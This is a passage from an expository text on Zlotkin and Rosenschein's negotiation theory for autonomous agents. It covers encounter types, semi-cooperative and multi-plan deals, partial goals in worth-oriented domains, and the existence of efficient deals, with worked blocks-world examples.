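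They define tidiness formally in a separate 1993 paper, and report that two tidy agents always have an acceptable deal if some joint plan achieves both goals. The informal description does not quite cover plans that require a lot of work from both agents. Suppose again that the only available plan has two roles that cost 4 each, and that agent 1 could achieve its goal alone for 1. Agent 1 would be worse off under the joint plan than alone, however much work agent 2 offers to do. The agents can have a deal only if agent 1's baseline is at least 4, whatever its stand-alone cost.

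### Four types of encounter

Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify an encounter by comparing the available deals with two alternatives: being alone in the world, and leaving the world unchanged.

In a *symmetric cooperative* encounter, some deal in the negotiation set is better for both agents than achieving their goals alone. Suppose the white block is in slot 1, the black block is in slot 2, and slot 3 is empty. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent would need 4 operations by itself, because it would first have to move the other block out of the way to slot 3. If they work together, each agent picks up one block and puts it in its new place, using 2 operations instead of 4.

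In a *symmetric compromise*, the agents have acceptable deals, but both would prefer to be alone. The encounter with the grey blocks is an example if the goals are worth 3 and 6. Alone, the agents would gain 1 and 4, but under the deal they gain 1/2 each. Both still prefer the deal to leaving the blocks where they are.

In a *non-symmetric cooperative/compromise* encounter, one agent benefits from the other's presence and the other would prefer to be alone. The earlier example, in which each role costs 4, becomes such an encounter if we treat 1 and 9 as the agents' stand-alone costs and let their goals be worth 5 and 10. Agent 1 accepts a role that costs 4, although it could have achieved its goal alone for 1. Agent 2's cost is 4 instead of 9. Their utilities are 1 and 6, and no lottery can make them more equal because the roles cost the same.

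In a *conflict*, the negotiation set is empty. Suppose the white block is again in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2. Agent 1 wants the white block on top of the black one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1. An agent working alone could achieve either goal in two operations, but no arrangement of the blocks satisfies both.

Contradictory goals are only one cause of conflict. The agents may instead have compatible goals but no sequence of operations that achieves them, or the only suitable plans may take more effort than the agents will accept. These causes matter to a designer because they call for different remedies. If the plans take too much effort, agents that value their goals more highly may still reach a deal. If two agents can't lift a heavy table, a third may help. Neither remedy works when one agent wants the white block above the black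 one and the other wants it below.

In the paper's diagrams, each goal is an oval region on a plane, and distance from the starting point represents cost. In a conflict over contradictory goals, the ovals don't overlap. In a compromise they do, but the overlap is farther from the starting point than the nearest part of either oval, so each agent has to go farther than it would to reach its own goal alone.

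In task oriented domains, every encounter is cooperative, if we include cases in which the agents neither gain nor lose by meeting. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (1990) used the word "cooperative" more broadly, for any domain whose negotiation sets are never empty. By 1996, Zlotkin and Rosenschein were applying the word to single encounters, and had separated agents that gain from meeting from those that would rather not have met but still accept a deal.

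### The classification test

The 1996 paper also gives a procedure for deciding whether a particular agent is in a cooperative situation or a compromise. It applies when the negotiation set is not empty, and runs as follows for agent 1:

1. If agent 1's worth is no more than its stand-alone cost, the situation is cooperative for agent 1.
2. Otherwise, lower agent 1's worth to its stand-alone cost and leave agent 2's worth unchanged.
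3. If the negotiation set is now empty, agent 1 is in a compromise. If not, the situation is cooperative for agent 1.

The first step makes sense because an agent whose goal is worth no more than its stand-alone cost gains nothing by acting alone, so the other agent's presence can't leave it worse off if it makes a deal possible. The other steps test whether agent 1 could still find a deal if it refused to accept more than its stand-alone cost.

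The procedure gives the expected answer in the non-symmetric example. If agent 1's worth drops from 5 to 1, either role would require more than its worth, so the situation is a compromise for agent 1. If agent 2's worth drops from 10 to 9, the agents still have a deal, so the situation is cooperative for agent 2.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein present the encounter with the grey blocks as their example of a compromise, in which both agents have to accept extra work, but this test makes it non-symmetric. When agent 1's worth drops from 3 to its stand-alone cost of 2 and agent 2's stays at 6, the sum is 8, exactly the cost of the plan. The negotiation set therefore still contains a deal, in which agent 1 always performs 2 operations and agent 2 always performs 6, so the situation is cooperative for agent 1. When agent 2's worth drops from 6 to 2 and agent 1's stays at 3, the sum is only 5, so the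 situation is a compromise for agent 2.

Agent 1's situation only just counts as cooperative. No role costs less than 2, so at best agent 1 does as well as it would alone. If agent 2's worth were even slightly below 6, the test would place agent 1 in a compromise too. The deal the agents actually make has an expected cost of 2.5 for agent 1, which is more than its cost of acting alone.

The problem also arises outside borderline cases. Suppose that both agents value their goals at 10. For each agent in turn, the test compares 2 + 10 with the plan's cost of 8. A deal remains possible in both cases, so both agents count as cooperative. Yet they will toss a fair coin for the roles, and each has an expected cost of 4, twice its cost alone. Both would rather be alone, so this is a compromise that the test fails to detect.

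The test is flawed because it changes only one worth at a time. Each agent passes because the other would be willing to do most of the work. But they can't both avoid the extra work in the same deal, since the plan costs 8 and their stand-alone costs total only 4. A symmetric cooperative encounter requires, by definition, a single deal that both agents prefer to being alone.

To check for such a deal, we can lower both agents' worths to their stand-alone costs before applying the sum and min conditions. A worth that is already below the agent's stand-alone cost stays as it is. If no deal passes, we can compare each agent's expected cost under the deal the mechanism selects with its stand-alone cost. For goals worth 3 and 6, the expected costs are 2.5 and 5.5, while each agent's stand-alone cost is 2, so both agents are in a compromise, as the paper's description of the example implies.

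### The same blocks under different rules

The starting state and the goals are not enough to determine the type of an encounter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the encounter with the grey blocks twice, first as a conflict with stand-alone cost as the baseline and later as a compromise with worth as the baseline. The blocks and the goals are identical in both cases. The table shows the result for several baselines, using the comparison of expected costs to identify compromises:

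| Baselines of agents 1 and 2 | Deals allowed | Result | Expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (stand-alone cost) | mixed | conflict: the plan costs 8 | – |
| 3 and 4 (worth) | mixed | conflict: the plan costs 8 | – |
| 1 and 9 (worth) | mixed | conflict: the cheaper role costs 2 | – |
| 4 and 5 (worth) | pure | conflict: neither agent will pay 6 | – |
| 4 and 5 (worth) | mixed | compromise | 3.5 and 4.5 |
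| 3 and 6 (worth) | mixed | compromise | 2.5 and 5.5 |
| 6 and 6 (tidy agents) | mixed | compromise | 4 and 4 |

The two rows for worths of 4 and 5 differ only in the deals that the protocol allows. Without a lottery, one agent would have to take the role that costs 6, which is more than either agent's goal is worth to it. With a lottery, agent 1 takes that role with probability 3/8 and agent 2 takes it with probability 5/8, and each gains 1/2 on average. The designers at the standards meeting can turn this conflict into a compromise by allowing lotteries, without changing the agents or the table.

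No choice of baseline can do this when one agent wants white on black and the other wants black on white, because every mixed joint plan must end in a state that satisfies both. The designers would have to allow deals in which only one agent achieves its goal. If each goal is worth more than the 2 operations it takes, both agents would rather toss a coin over whose goal to pursue than leave the blocks where they are.

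## What can agents agree on when their goals cannot both be fully met?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein started with a simple deal for agents with contradictory goals, a coin toss to decide whose goal to pursue. They then looked for ways the agents could gain more from this deal by cooperating before or after the toss. They also studied agents that can partly achieve their goals, which allows them to agree on outcomes between full success and failure.

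### A coin toss over whose goal to pursue

In the simplest deal of this kind, agent 1 pursues its goal alone with probability p, and agent 2 pursues its own with probability 1 − p. The agents negotiate over p, and the world stays as it is if they fail to agree. Let w₁ and w₂ be the worths of the two goals and c₁ and c₂ their stand-alone costs. Agent 1's expected utility is p(w₁ − c₁) and agent 2's is (1 − p)(w₂ − c₂), so the product is

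p(1 − p) · (w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂)

In the product of the agents' utilities, only the factor p(1 − p) depends on the coin. It equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², which is highest at p = 1/2. So as long as each agent would gain by winning, a product maximizing mechanism has them toss a fair coin, whatever their worths and costs. This follows because changing the units of either agent's utility doesn't change which deal maximizes the product. If each agent's utility is scaled so that winning counts as 1, the two agents are in identical positions.

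Suppose that agent 1 values white on black at 12 and agent 2 values black on white at 4. Either arrangement takes 2 operations, so agent 1 gets a utility of 10 if its arrangement is chosen, and agent 2 gets 2 if its own is. If a fair coin decides, their expected utilities are 5 and 1. If agent 1 won with probability 0.6, their expected utilities would be 6 and 0.8, and the product of the two would fall from 5 to 4.8.

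The agents have equal chances here but not equal expected gains. To equalize the gains, they would have to give agent 1 only a one-in-six chance of winning, and each would then expect a gain of 5/3. Designers have to choose between these ideas of fairness in a conflict, but not in a subadditive task oriented domain, where the product rule also gives equal gains.

The fair coin can also be wasteful. The agents expect a total utility of 6 from the toss, but the total would be 10 if agent 1 always won. Agent 2 has no reason to accept that, since it would get nothing. With money, agent 1 could achieve its goal and pay half of its gain to agent 2. Each would then have 5, which is as much as agent 1 expects from the toss and much more than agent 2 does. Promises of future help might serve the same purpose, but the theory treats every negotiation as isolated. Without such a transfer, any change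 in p helps one agent and hurts the other, so the fair toss is Pareto optimal among tosses even though it doesn't maximize the sum of utilities.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein note one exception to the fair coin. If the starting state already satisfies agent 1, it will let the negotiation fail rather than risk losing what it has. They add that the deal with the highest product would still be a fair toss, but this is true only if the product counts agent 1's utility from zero. Without a deal, agent 1 would keep the full worth of its goal. Compared with that, any toss it might lose gives it a negative gain and is not individually rational.

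### Cooperating before the toss

Agents whose goals conflict may still want some of the same things. In one example, a block is in slot 2. Agent 1 wants it in slot 3 and agent 2 wants it in slot 1, but both want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. Each agent values its whole goal at 12. Working alone, it would need 2 operations to move the single block and 8 to reverse the stack, or 10 in total.

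If the agents toss a fair coin immediately, the winner gains 12 − 10 = 2 and the loser gains nothing, so each expects to gain 1. But they can reverse the stack together with 2 operations each. Both goals require the reversal, so the agents can do it first and then toss a coin to decide where the single block goes.

This is a *semi-cooperative deal*. It consists of an intermediate state t, a mixed joint plan J that takes the world from its starting state to t, and a probability q that agent 1 wins a coin toss held in t. The winner goes on alone to its goal. Let rᵢ be agent i's expected cost in the joint plan, cᵢ(t) its cost of reaching its goal alone from t, and qᵢ its probability of winning. If the loser gets nothing from the winner's goal, then

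Utilityᵢ = qᵢ · (wᵢ − cᵢ(t)) − rᵢ

An agent incurs rᵢ whether it wins or loses, but incurs cᵢ(t) only if it wins. In the example, each agent's utility is (12 − 2)/2 − 2 = 3. This is the average of the winner's utility of 8, after doing 4 operations, and the loser's utility of −2, after doing 2 operations without reaching its goal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give 4 for this example, but their general formula gives 3. They calculate half of 12 − 2 − 2, which leaves out the loser's cost of helping to reverse the stack. They apply the formula correctly to the same blocks with different worths. The mistake overstates the benefit of cooperating first but doesn't change the conclusion, since 3 is still better than 1.

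In one of those other cases, a semi-cooperative deal makes it worthwhile to pursue goals that neither agent would pursue alone. If each goal is worth only 8, an agent that did all 10 operations would lose 2, and an immediate coin toss would give each agent an expected utility of −1. If the agents reverse the stack together before the toss, each has an expected utility of (8 − 2)/2 − 2 = 1.

The agents benefit because they can reverse the stack in fewer operations together than one could alone. Wanting the same thing would not be enough. Suppose the shared part of their goals were to move one more block, which takes 2 operations. If they drew lots before the main toss to decide who moves it, each would expect to do 1 operation. Each would also expect to do 1 if they left the block to the winner of the main toss, since each wins half the time. Cooperating before the toss raises their total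 utility only if the joint work takes fewer operations than it saves the winner. Reversing the stack together meets this condition because it takes 4 operations and saves the winner 8.

The coin in a semi-cooperative deal need not be fair. Write aᵢ for wᵢ − cᵢ(t), the amount agent i gains by winning once the joint work is over. If the agents cannot change how they share the joint work, the product of their utilities is highest at

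q = 1/2 + (r₁/a₁ − r₂/a₂)/2

provided that this leaves neither with a negative utility. In the example, both agents pay 2 and stand to gain 10, so q is 1/2. If agent 2's goal were worth 22 instead of 12, it would stand to gain 20, and q would rise to 0.55. The agents' utilities would then be 3.5 and 7. Agent 1 gets the better odds because it puts in the same work for a smaller prize. With no joint work, r₁ and r₂ are zero and the formula gives the fair coin again.

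### Preferring a gamble to certain success

Semi-cooperative deals were designed for conflicts, but agents can also use them when a joint plan could achieve both goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that both agents may then prefer a deal under which one of them is sure to fail.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example uses a table with 17 slots. The first 15 hold five copies of the earlier encounter with the grey blocks. In that encounter, each agent alone would put its own block on the other's, and satisfying both agents means moving all four blocks. Slots 16 and 17 each hold a stack of two blocks that both agents want to reverse. An agent working alone would need 2 operations for each copy and 8 for each stack, or 26 in total, which is also what its goal is worth.

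Suppose the agents carry out a plan that achieves both agents' goals in full. Reversing the two stacks takes each agent 4 operations. Each copy of the grey block problem takes 8 operations, and the agents draw lots for the roles, so each expects to do 4 operations per copy, or 20 for all five. Each agent therefore expects to do 24 operations in total, and its utility is 2.

The agents could instead reverse the stacks together and then toss a fair coin. The winner solves the other five problems the way it wants, using 10 more operations. It gains 26 − 4 − 10 = 12, while the loser is 4 worse off than if it had done nothing. Each agent's expected utility is 4, twice what it gets from the plan that is certain to achieve its goal.

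The agents prefer the gamble because it takes 18 operations in total, while the plan for both goals takes 48. The 30 extra operations would achieve one more goal, which is worth only 26. If each goal were worth 30, both deals would give each agent a utility of 6, and above that the agents would prefer the plan for both goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore call this a borderline situation, which arises only when the worths are low. The result doesn't require a taste for risk, but it assumes that agents care only about expected utility. A company that needs its agent to succeed might reasonably refuse the gamble.

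To compare such deals, the agents must account for cases where one agent's victory also satisfies the other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore redefine the utility of a semi-cooperative deal as the expected worth of the final state minus the agent's expected cost. A state is worth wᵢ to agent i if it satisfies the agent's goal and zero if it doesn't. In a conflict, the final state is worth zero to the loser, so the new definition gives the same utility as the formula above.

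With this definition, Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents in such an encounter can gain from semi-cooperative deals only by giving up any chance of achieving both goals. More exactly, if a semi-cooperative deal is in the negotiation set and at least one result of its coin toss would satisfy both agents, then some mixed joint plan gives each agent the same utility as the deal does.

The proof has two cases. In the first, both agents will be satisfied whoever wins the toss. The toss then decides only who does the remaining work, and the agents could have included that work in their joint plan and drawn lots over its roles. In the second, both agents will be satisfied if agent 1 wins, but only agent 2 will be satisfied if agent 2 wins. Agent 1 would then rather win, and agent 2 would rather lose, because agent 1 would achieve agent 2's goal without any more work from agent 2. They therefore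 do at least as well if agent 1 always wins, which again gives a joint plan that always achieves both goals.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a product maximizing mechanism over semi-cooperative deals a *unified negotiation protocol*, because agents can use it in a cooperative encounter, a compromise or a conflict. They had presented a protocol of this kind in *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains*. It spares the agents the task of working out which type of encounter they are in before they know what kind of deal to look for. (Whether the set of possible deals always contains an efficient one is a separate question.)

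They also argue that agents will certainly do no worse with semi-cooperative deals than with mixed joint plans, since every mixed joint plan remains available. This is true of the highest product of the agents' utilities, but an individual agent can do worse. Suppose agent 1's goal is worth 22 and agent 2's is worth 4, and each could achieve its own goal alone for 2. One agent could achieve both goals for 20, and no useful joint work is possible before the coin toss.

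If the agents can use only mixed joint plans, they have 22 + 4 − 20 = 6 units of utility to share. Agent 1 does all the work with probability 0.95, and each agent gets 3, for a product of 9. A fair toss over whose goal to pursue would give agent 1 a utility of 10 and agent 2 a utility of 1, for a product of 10. Once the protocol allows semi-cooperative deals, the agents switch to the toss because its product is higher, and agent 2's utility falls from 3 to 1. Total utility rises from 6 to 11, but a company that expects its agents to be in agent 2's position would have good reason to oppose the change at the standards meeting.

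### Working together after the toss

In a semi-cooperative deal, the agent that loses the coin toss stops working. Zlotkin and Rosenschein next asked what the agents could gain if the loser kept helping.

Suppose slots 2 and 3 each hold a stack of two blocks. Agent 1 wants to reverse the stack in slot 3 and leave the other unchanged. Agent 2 wants to reverse the stack in slot 2 and leave the one in slot 3 unchanged. Each goal is worth 10 and would take a single agent 8 operations. The agents have no reason to work together before a coin toss, because any progress towards one goal is useless or harmful to the other. The best semi-cooperative deal is therefore to toss the coin immediately and let the winner reverse its chosen stack by itself. Each agent's expected utility is (10 − 8)/2 = 1.

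But two agents working together can reverse either stack with 2 operations each. They can agree to toss a coin and then work together on the winner's goal. The winner gains 10 − 2 = 8 and the loser gains −2, so each agent's expected gain is 3. That is more than the 1 they expect from the semi-cooperative deal, and more than the 2 each would gain if it were alone in the world. Each agent now has reason to welcome the other's help in lifting blocks, even though their goals contradict each other and have no part in common.

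This is a *multi-plan deal*, written (δ₁, δ₂, q). The agents carry out δ₁, a mixed joint plan that achieves agent 1's goal, with probability q. Otherwise they carry out δ₂, which achieves agent 2's goal. If each plan satisfies only the agent it is meant for, agent i's utility is

Utilityᵢ = qᵢ · (wᵢ − Costᵢ(δᵢ)) − (1 − qᵢ) · Costᵢ(δⱼ)

where j is the other agent and qᵢ is again agent i's probability of winning. The last term is the work that agent i expects to do for the other's benefit. The loser would prefer to stop work as soon as it sees the coin, so this kind of deal depends more heavily than a semi-cooperative one on the assumption that agents keep their commitments.

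Multi-plan deals are also useful when goals are compatible. Utility is still the expected worth of the final state minus the expected cost, so an agent gets credit for its goal under either plan if both plans achieve it. In an earlier example, the agents tossed a fair coin to decide whether to work together, at a cost of 4 each, or leave agent 2 to do everything at a cost of 14. This deal helped both agents although no mixed joint plan was acceptable to both, and each of its plans achieved both goals. Multi-plan deals can therefore improve on mixed joint plans even when neither agent risks failure, which the theorem above shows is impossible for semi-cooperative deals.

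The two plans can also give each agent a fixed role. The agents then divide the work by adjusting the probability of each plan instead of drawing lots for roles, so neither has to be able to do the other's part. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that it may therefore be unnecessary to assume the agents have equal abilities here.

This also helps the couple with one car, who could not simply swap roles. They could toss a coin between two plans: either he drops her at her workplace and drives on to his, or she drops him at his and drives on to hers. They both get to work either way, and the coin toss determines who has the longer trip.

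### The deal hierarchy

Zlotkin and Rosenschein arrange these deals in a hierarchy in which each kind includes the one before it:

pure deals ⊆ mixed deals ⊆ semi-cooperative deals ⊆ multi-plan deals

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A deal of one kind can be rewritten as a deal of the next as follows:

- **Pure to mixed.** Carry out the same joint plan J, with probability 1 that each agent takes its original role.
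- **Mixed to semi-cooperative.** Treat the final state of the mixed joint plan as the intermediate state. Both agents are already satisfied there, so whoever wins the toss has nothing left to do.
- **Semi-cooperative to multi-plan.** Toss the coin at the start instead of in the intermediate state t. If agent 1 wins, the agents carry out the joint plan to t, and then agent 1's goal is completed from there. If agent 2 wins, they do the same for agent 2's goal.

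The last translation preserves the agents' expected costs, but it may change who does each piece of work. A semi-cooperative deal may include one lottery over the roles in the joint plan and another over whose goal to pursue. Each half of a multi-plan deal has only one lottery over roles, so the agents may have to combine the joint work with the winner's later work.

Suppose that one role in the joint plan takes 6 operations and the other takes 2, and the agents toss a fair coin for them. If agent 1 then wins the main toss, it does 4 more operations alone. Given that it wins, it expects to do 4 + 4 = 8 operations in total, and agent 2 expects to do 4. A single lottery can give the same expected work if the 4 later operations are added to the larger role, so that the roles take 10 and 2 operations. If agent 1 takes the larger role with probability 3/4, it expects to do 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2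 = 8 operations, and agent 2 expects to do the remaining 4.

The same method always works. Suppose the roles in the joint plan cost R and r, with R at least as large as r, and the winner's later work costs c. The winner's expected cost is between r + c and R + c. The combined plan has roles that cost R + c and r, so a lottery over them can produce any expected cost between r and R + c, including the winner's original one. The total cost is the same in both deals, so the loser's expected cost also matches. However, the loser sometimes has to finish the winner's goal under the combined plan, which it never does in the original deal.

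The worked examples show what each agent expects from the different kinds of deal:

| Encounter | Worth of each goal | Mixed | Semi-cooperative | Multi-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block wanted in two places, and a shared stack | 12 | no deal | 3 | 3 |
| Five grey block problems and two shared stacks | 26 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Each agent wants a different stack reversed | 10 | no deal | 1 | 3 |

The loser's help after the coin toss saves no work in the first two encounters. By then the winner only has to move single blocks, and two agents cannot do that in fewer operations than one. In the last encounter, the winner still has to reverse a stack, so the loser's help saves half the work.

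### Goals that agents can achieve in part

All of these deals treat a goal as something an agent either achieves or doesn't. The loser of a toss gets nothing from the final state, even if that state is very close to its goal. In a *worth oriented domain*, each agent i instead has a function Wᵢ that gives a value to every state of the world. Rosenschein and Zlotkin explain that agents can then negotiate over plans, schedules and "goal relaxation", which means that an agent may settle for a state somewhat worse than its favourite.

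Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example is a multi-agent version of the TileWorld, a test environment that Martha Pollack had introduced. Agents move around a grid with obstacles and push tiles into holes. Each hole may be valuable to one or more agents. An agent most wants all the holes it values to be filled, but it prefers some filled to none.

A small case shows why this matters. Suppose that the grid has only two tiles, and that each agent has one hole worth 7 to it and another worth 3. The holes are all different, and pushing the tiles costs nothing. The agents can reach these states, among others:

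| Where the tiles go | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in agent 1's holes | 10 | 0 |
| Both in agent 2's holes | 0 | 10 |
| One in each agent's better hole | 7 | 7 |

If the agents count only their favourite states as success, they are in conflict, and the best they can do is toss a fair coin, which gives each an expected worth of 5. If they can put a value on the middle state, they will choose it, because each gets 7 for certain. The product of their utilities rises from 25 to 49.

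A designer could try to get the same result in a state oriented domain by setting a lower goal, such as having at least the better hole filled. Both agents could then succeed. But an agent with that goal would have no reason to prefer an outcome worth 10 to one worth 7, so if it were alone on the grid, it would leave the second tile where it was.

A fair coin toss is sometimes better than the middle state, in which the agents split the tiles. If each agent valued one filled hole at 4 and both together at 10, the toss would give each an average of 5, while the middle state would give each 4. When the agents are in symmetric positions like these, the middle state is better than the toss if it gives each agent more than half the value of its favourite state.

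The July 1996 paper on such goals, *Compromise in negotiation* (1996), uses multi-plan deals to let agents negotiate over how far to satisfy each of them and, in parallel, over the joint plan that gets them there. The connection was already in place five years earlier, when *Cooperation and Conflict Resolution via Negotiation Among Autonomous Agents in Noncooperative Domains* (1991) presented multi-plan deals as suitable for both fixed and flexible goals. The definition of utility needs little change. If f₁ and f₂ are the final states of the two plans, then

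Utilityᵢ = q · [Wᵢ(f₁) − Costᵢ(δ₁)] + (1 − q) · [Wᵢ(f₂) − Costᵢ(δ₂)]

Neither final state now has to be either agent's favourite. The agents can choose plans that both end in a compromise, or toss a coin between a compromise and a state that one of them prefers.

A lottery between states is useful when a compromise favours one agent. Suppose that agent 1's holes are worth 8 and 2, while agent 2 values one filled hole at 4 and both together at 10. With one tile each, the agents get 8 and 4, for a product of 32. If they choose this state with probability 5/6 and otherwise put both tiles in agent 2's holes, agent 1 expects 6⅔ and agent 2 expects 5. The product is then 33⅓, the highest any lottery can give here. The lottery moves some utility from agent 1 to agent 2, which the agents could not do by dividing two indivisible tiles.

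An agent that gets more from a compromise can also make up for it by doing more of the work needed to reach it. Suppose that a state is worth 8 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and that reaching it requires one role that costs 3 and another that costs 1. If agent 1 takes the role that costs 1, the agents' utilities are 7 and 1. If it takes the role that costs 3, they are 5 and 3.

Partial goals also make the starting state more important, because an agent may already have part of what it wants. In the example with holes worth 7 and 3 to each agent, suppose one tile is already in agent 1's better hole and cannot come out. Without any deal, agent 1 has a worth of 7 and agent 2 has nothing. They can negotiate only over the other tile, which would add 3 to agent 1's worth or 7 to agent 2's.

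If the agents count their utilities from zero, the product rule gives the tile to agent 2, and both end up with 7. Agent 1 then gains nothing from the negotiation. If they count only what each gains over the starting state, the product is highest with the simple coin toss, which gives each an even chance of getting the tile. Agent 1 then expects a worth of 8.5 and agent 2 expects 3.5.

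## Does an efficient deal always exist?

Allowing more kinds of deal gives the agents more to choose from but doesn't by itself guarantee that an efficient deal exists. If the agents could always improve on an acceptable deal, the negotiation set would be empty, and a product-maximizing mechanism would have nothing to select.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein address this problem for semi-cooperative deals, in which the agents work together up to an intermediate state and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. They state that the negotiation set over these deals is not empty if the worth each agent assigns to its goal is at least the cost of achieving it alone.

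Their short proof has two steps. First, the agents can skip the joint work and toss the coin in the starting state. If agent i wins with probability qᵢ, its utility is at least qᵢ(wᵢ − cᵢ), where wᵢ is the worth of its goal and cᵢ its stand-alone cost. This is never negative, so both agents accept the toss whatever the odds. Second, at least one acceptable deal is Pareto optimal because the space of deals is compact. They say it is compact because the agents have only a finite number of operations and the worth of their goals is bounded.

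The first line proves more than the theorem states. Only one agent's goal has to be worth its stand-alone cost, because the agents can set the odds so that this agent always wins. Suppose that agent 1 values white on black at 1, although it takes 2 operations, and agent 2 values black on white at 12. If agent 2 always wins, agent 1's utility is 0 and agent 2's is 10, so both accept. Even this weaker condition isn't necessary. In the earlier example with a shared stack, neither goal was worth its stand-alone cost, yet both agents gained by reversing the stack together before the toss.

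The odds do matter in the exceptional case where the starting state already satisfies agent 1. Even then, the agents have an acceptable deal, in which agent 1 is certain to win and leaves the world as it is.

Whether a deal is efficient depends on which deals the protocol allows. For example, when each agent wanted a different stack reversed, an immediate fair coin toss was efficient among semi-cooperative deals, but a multi-plan deal was better for both agents.

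### What compactness means

Among finitely many deals, at least one must have the highest total utility, because we could compare them one by one. Among infinitely many, there may be no highest total. Tao's *Compactness and Compactification* describes compact sets as "almost finite", meaning that they may be infinite but still behave like finite sets in certain ways. One example is the set of all numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. Any continuous function on this set (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) reaches a highest value. More generally, nLab's *extreme value theorem* states that a continuous function on a compact space attains a maximum and a minimum.

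The endpoints matter. Take the earlier conflict in which winning the toss is worth 10 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2 after costs. If agent 1 wins with probability q, the sum of their expected utilities is

10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

The highest possible sum is 10, at q = 1. But if agent 2 insisted on some chance of winning, q would have to be less than 1. The sum would be 9.2 at q = 0.9 and 9.92 at q = 0.99, and the agents could always raise it by moving q closer to 1, so no deal would have the highest sum. Individual rationality avoids this problem because it allows an agent to accept a utility of exactly zero.

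A set is *closed* if it includes its endpoints or, more generally, its boundary. A compact set of numbers must be both closed and bounded. The function f(x) = x, for instance, has no highest value on the entire number line, which is unbounded. Tao cites the Heine-Borel theorem, by which every closed and bounded set of points in ordinary space is compact.

The lotteries in a semi-cooperative deal satisfy both conditions. The first sets the probability that an agent takes a given role in the joint plan, and the second sets the probability that it wins the coin toss. Each probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs form a square that includes its edges. The plans are harder to deal with, because the agents may have infinitely many to choose from.

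### From finitely many operations to finitely many plans

A finite number of operations doesn't by itself make the space of deals compact. On a table with four slots, for example, an agent has only eight operations, since it can pick up a block from each slot or put one down in it. But it can lift a block and put it back any number of times, and each repetition makes a new plan.

We still need to show that the agents will reject all but finitely many of these plans because they cost too much. In an acceptable deal, neither agent has a negative utility, so the sum of their utilities isn't negative either. This sum is the expected worth of the final state to both agents minus their expected total cost. The final state can be worth no more than w₁ + w₂, so the joint plan can't cost more than that. The lottery over roles doesn't affect this limit, because it only decides which agent takes which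 role and doesn't change the total cost.

If each goal is worth 12 and every operation costs 1, the joint plan can contain at most 24 operations. If the goals conflict, only one agent can succeed, so the final state is worth 12 in total and the limit falls to 12. In either case, the costs of the two roles are whole numbers that add up to no more than 24, so there are at most 325 possible pairs of costs.

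The same reasoning works when operations have different costs, provided that there are finitely many kinds of operation, each with a fixed positive cost, and that the cost of a role is the sum of the costs of its operations. If ε is the lowest operation cost, an acceptable joint plan has at most (w₁ + w₂)/ε operations. There are only finitely many such plans, and they lead to finitely many intermediate states.

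Now take one of these joint plans, which leads to some intermediate state t. Agent i's utility is

Utilityᵢ = qᵢ · [wᵢ − cᵢ(t)] + (1 − qᵢ) · Wᵢ(fⱼ) − rᵢ

Here cᵢ(t) is its cost of reaching its goal alone from t, Wᵢ(fⱼ) is the worth to it of the state that the other agent reaches by winning, and rᵢ is its expected cost in the joint plan. For a given plan, only the two lottery probabilities can vary. A small change in either makes only a small change in the utilities, so both utilities are continuous. (If an agent cannot reach its goal from t at all, the agents can consider only deals in which it never wins from there.)

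The acceptable deals for this plan form a closed subset of the square of probabilities, because an agent accepts a utility of zero. If there are any, one has the highest sum of utilities. There are finitely many plans, so we can take this deal from each plan that has one and choose the deal with the highest sum. At least one plan has an acceptable deal, since the agents can always do no joint work and toss the coin immediately.

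The deal chosen this way is Pareto optimal because any improvement on it would also be acceptable and have a higher sum. This completes the proof, but the proof doesn't give the agents a quick way to find the deal.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's definition of a state oriented domain allows any set of joint plans, with any positive costs, so the number of operations can be infinite and there may be no lowest cost. Suppose two agents want the same parcel delivered, and each values this at 2. Either agent can deliver it, and driving more slowly uses less fuel. A trip that takes n hours costs 1 + 1/n, so the cost is 2 for one hour, 1½ for two hours and 1⅓ for three.

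The agents could toss a fair coin to decide who drives, and both would gain. But for any trip they chose, a slower one would be better for both. They have infinitely many acceptable deals, but none is efficient, so the negotiation set is empty. The stand-alone cost is also undefined, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein define it as the minimum cost over all plans, and no minimum exists.

The problem arises because the trips have infinitely many different costs. If the rules limited trips to ten hours, the ten-hour trip would have the lowest cost and the agents could choose it. Requiring every operation to cost at least 1 wouldn't help, since every trip already does.

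In some domains, an efficient deal exists even though the number of operations is infinite. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agents can rent an unlimited number of trucks at every warehouse. Loading a container onto each truck is a separate operation, but every loading costs 1. If the number of warehouses is finite, there are also only finitely many driving costs, because these depend on the distances between warehouses. When two plans achieve the same goals at the same cost to each agent, they give the agents the same utilities, so the agents need to consider only one of them.

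**Free operations.** A limit on total cost doesn't limit the number of free operations. When agents share a communication line, for example, only waiting has a cost. The world state records how long each agent has used the line, so an agent could move through any number of states at no cost. If a plan satisfies both agents, their utilities depend only on their waiting times, and a limit on cost leaves finitely many of those. But in a semi-cooperative deal, the cost of finishing alone may also depend on the intermediate state. With infinitely many such states, the proof has to handle separately the case where this cost has no upper limit.

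**Unlikely but long plans.** Multi-plan deals, in which a weighted coin toss chooses between two joint plans, raise a similar problem even when every operation costs 1. Suppose both agents want the same stack reversed and each values this at 12. Under the first plan, they reverse the stack with 2 operations each. Under the second, they also lift and replace blocks until each has done 2,000 operations. If they carry out the second plan with probability 1/1,000, it adds about 2 to each agent's expected cost. Each still has an expected utility of about 8, so both would accept the deal. The lower the probability, the longer the second plan can be. Limiting the expected cost to w₁ + w₂ therefore still leaves infinitely many plans.

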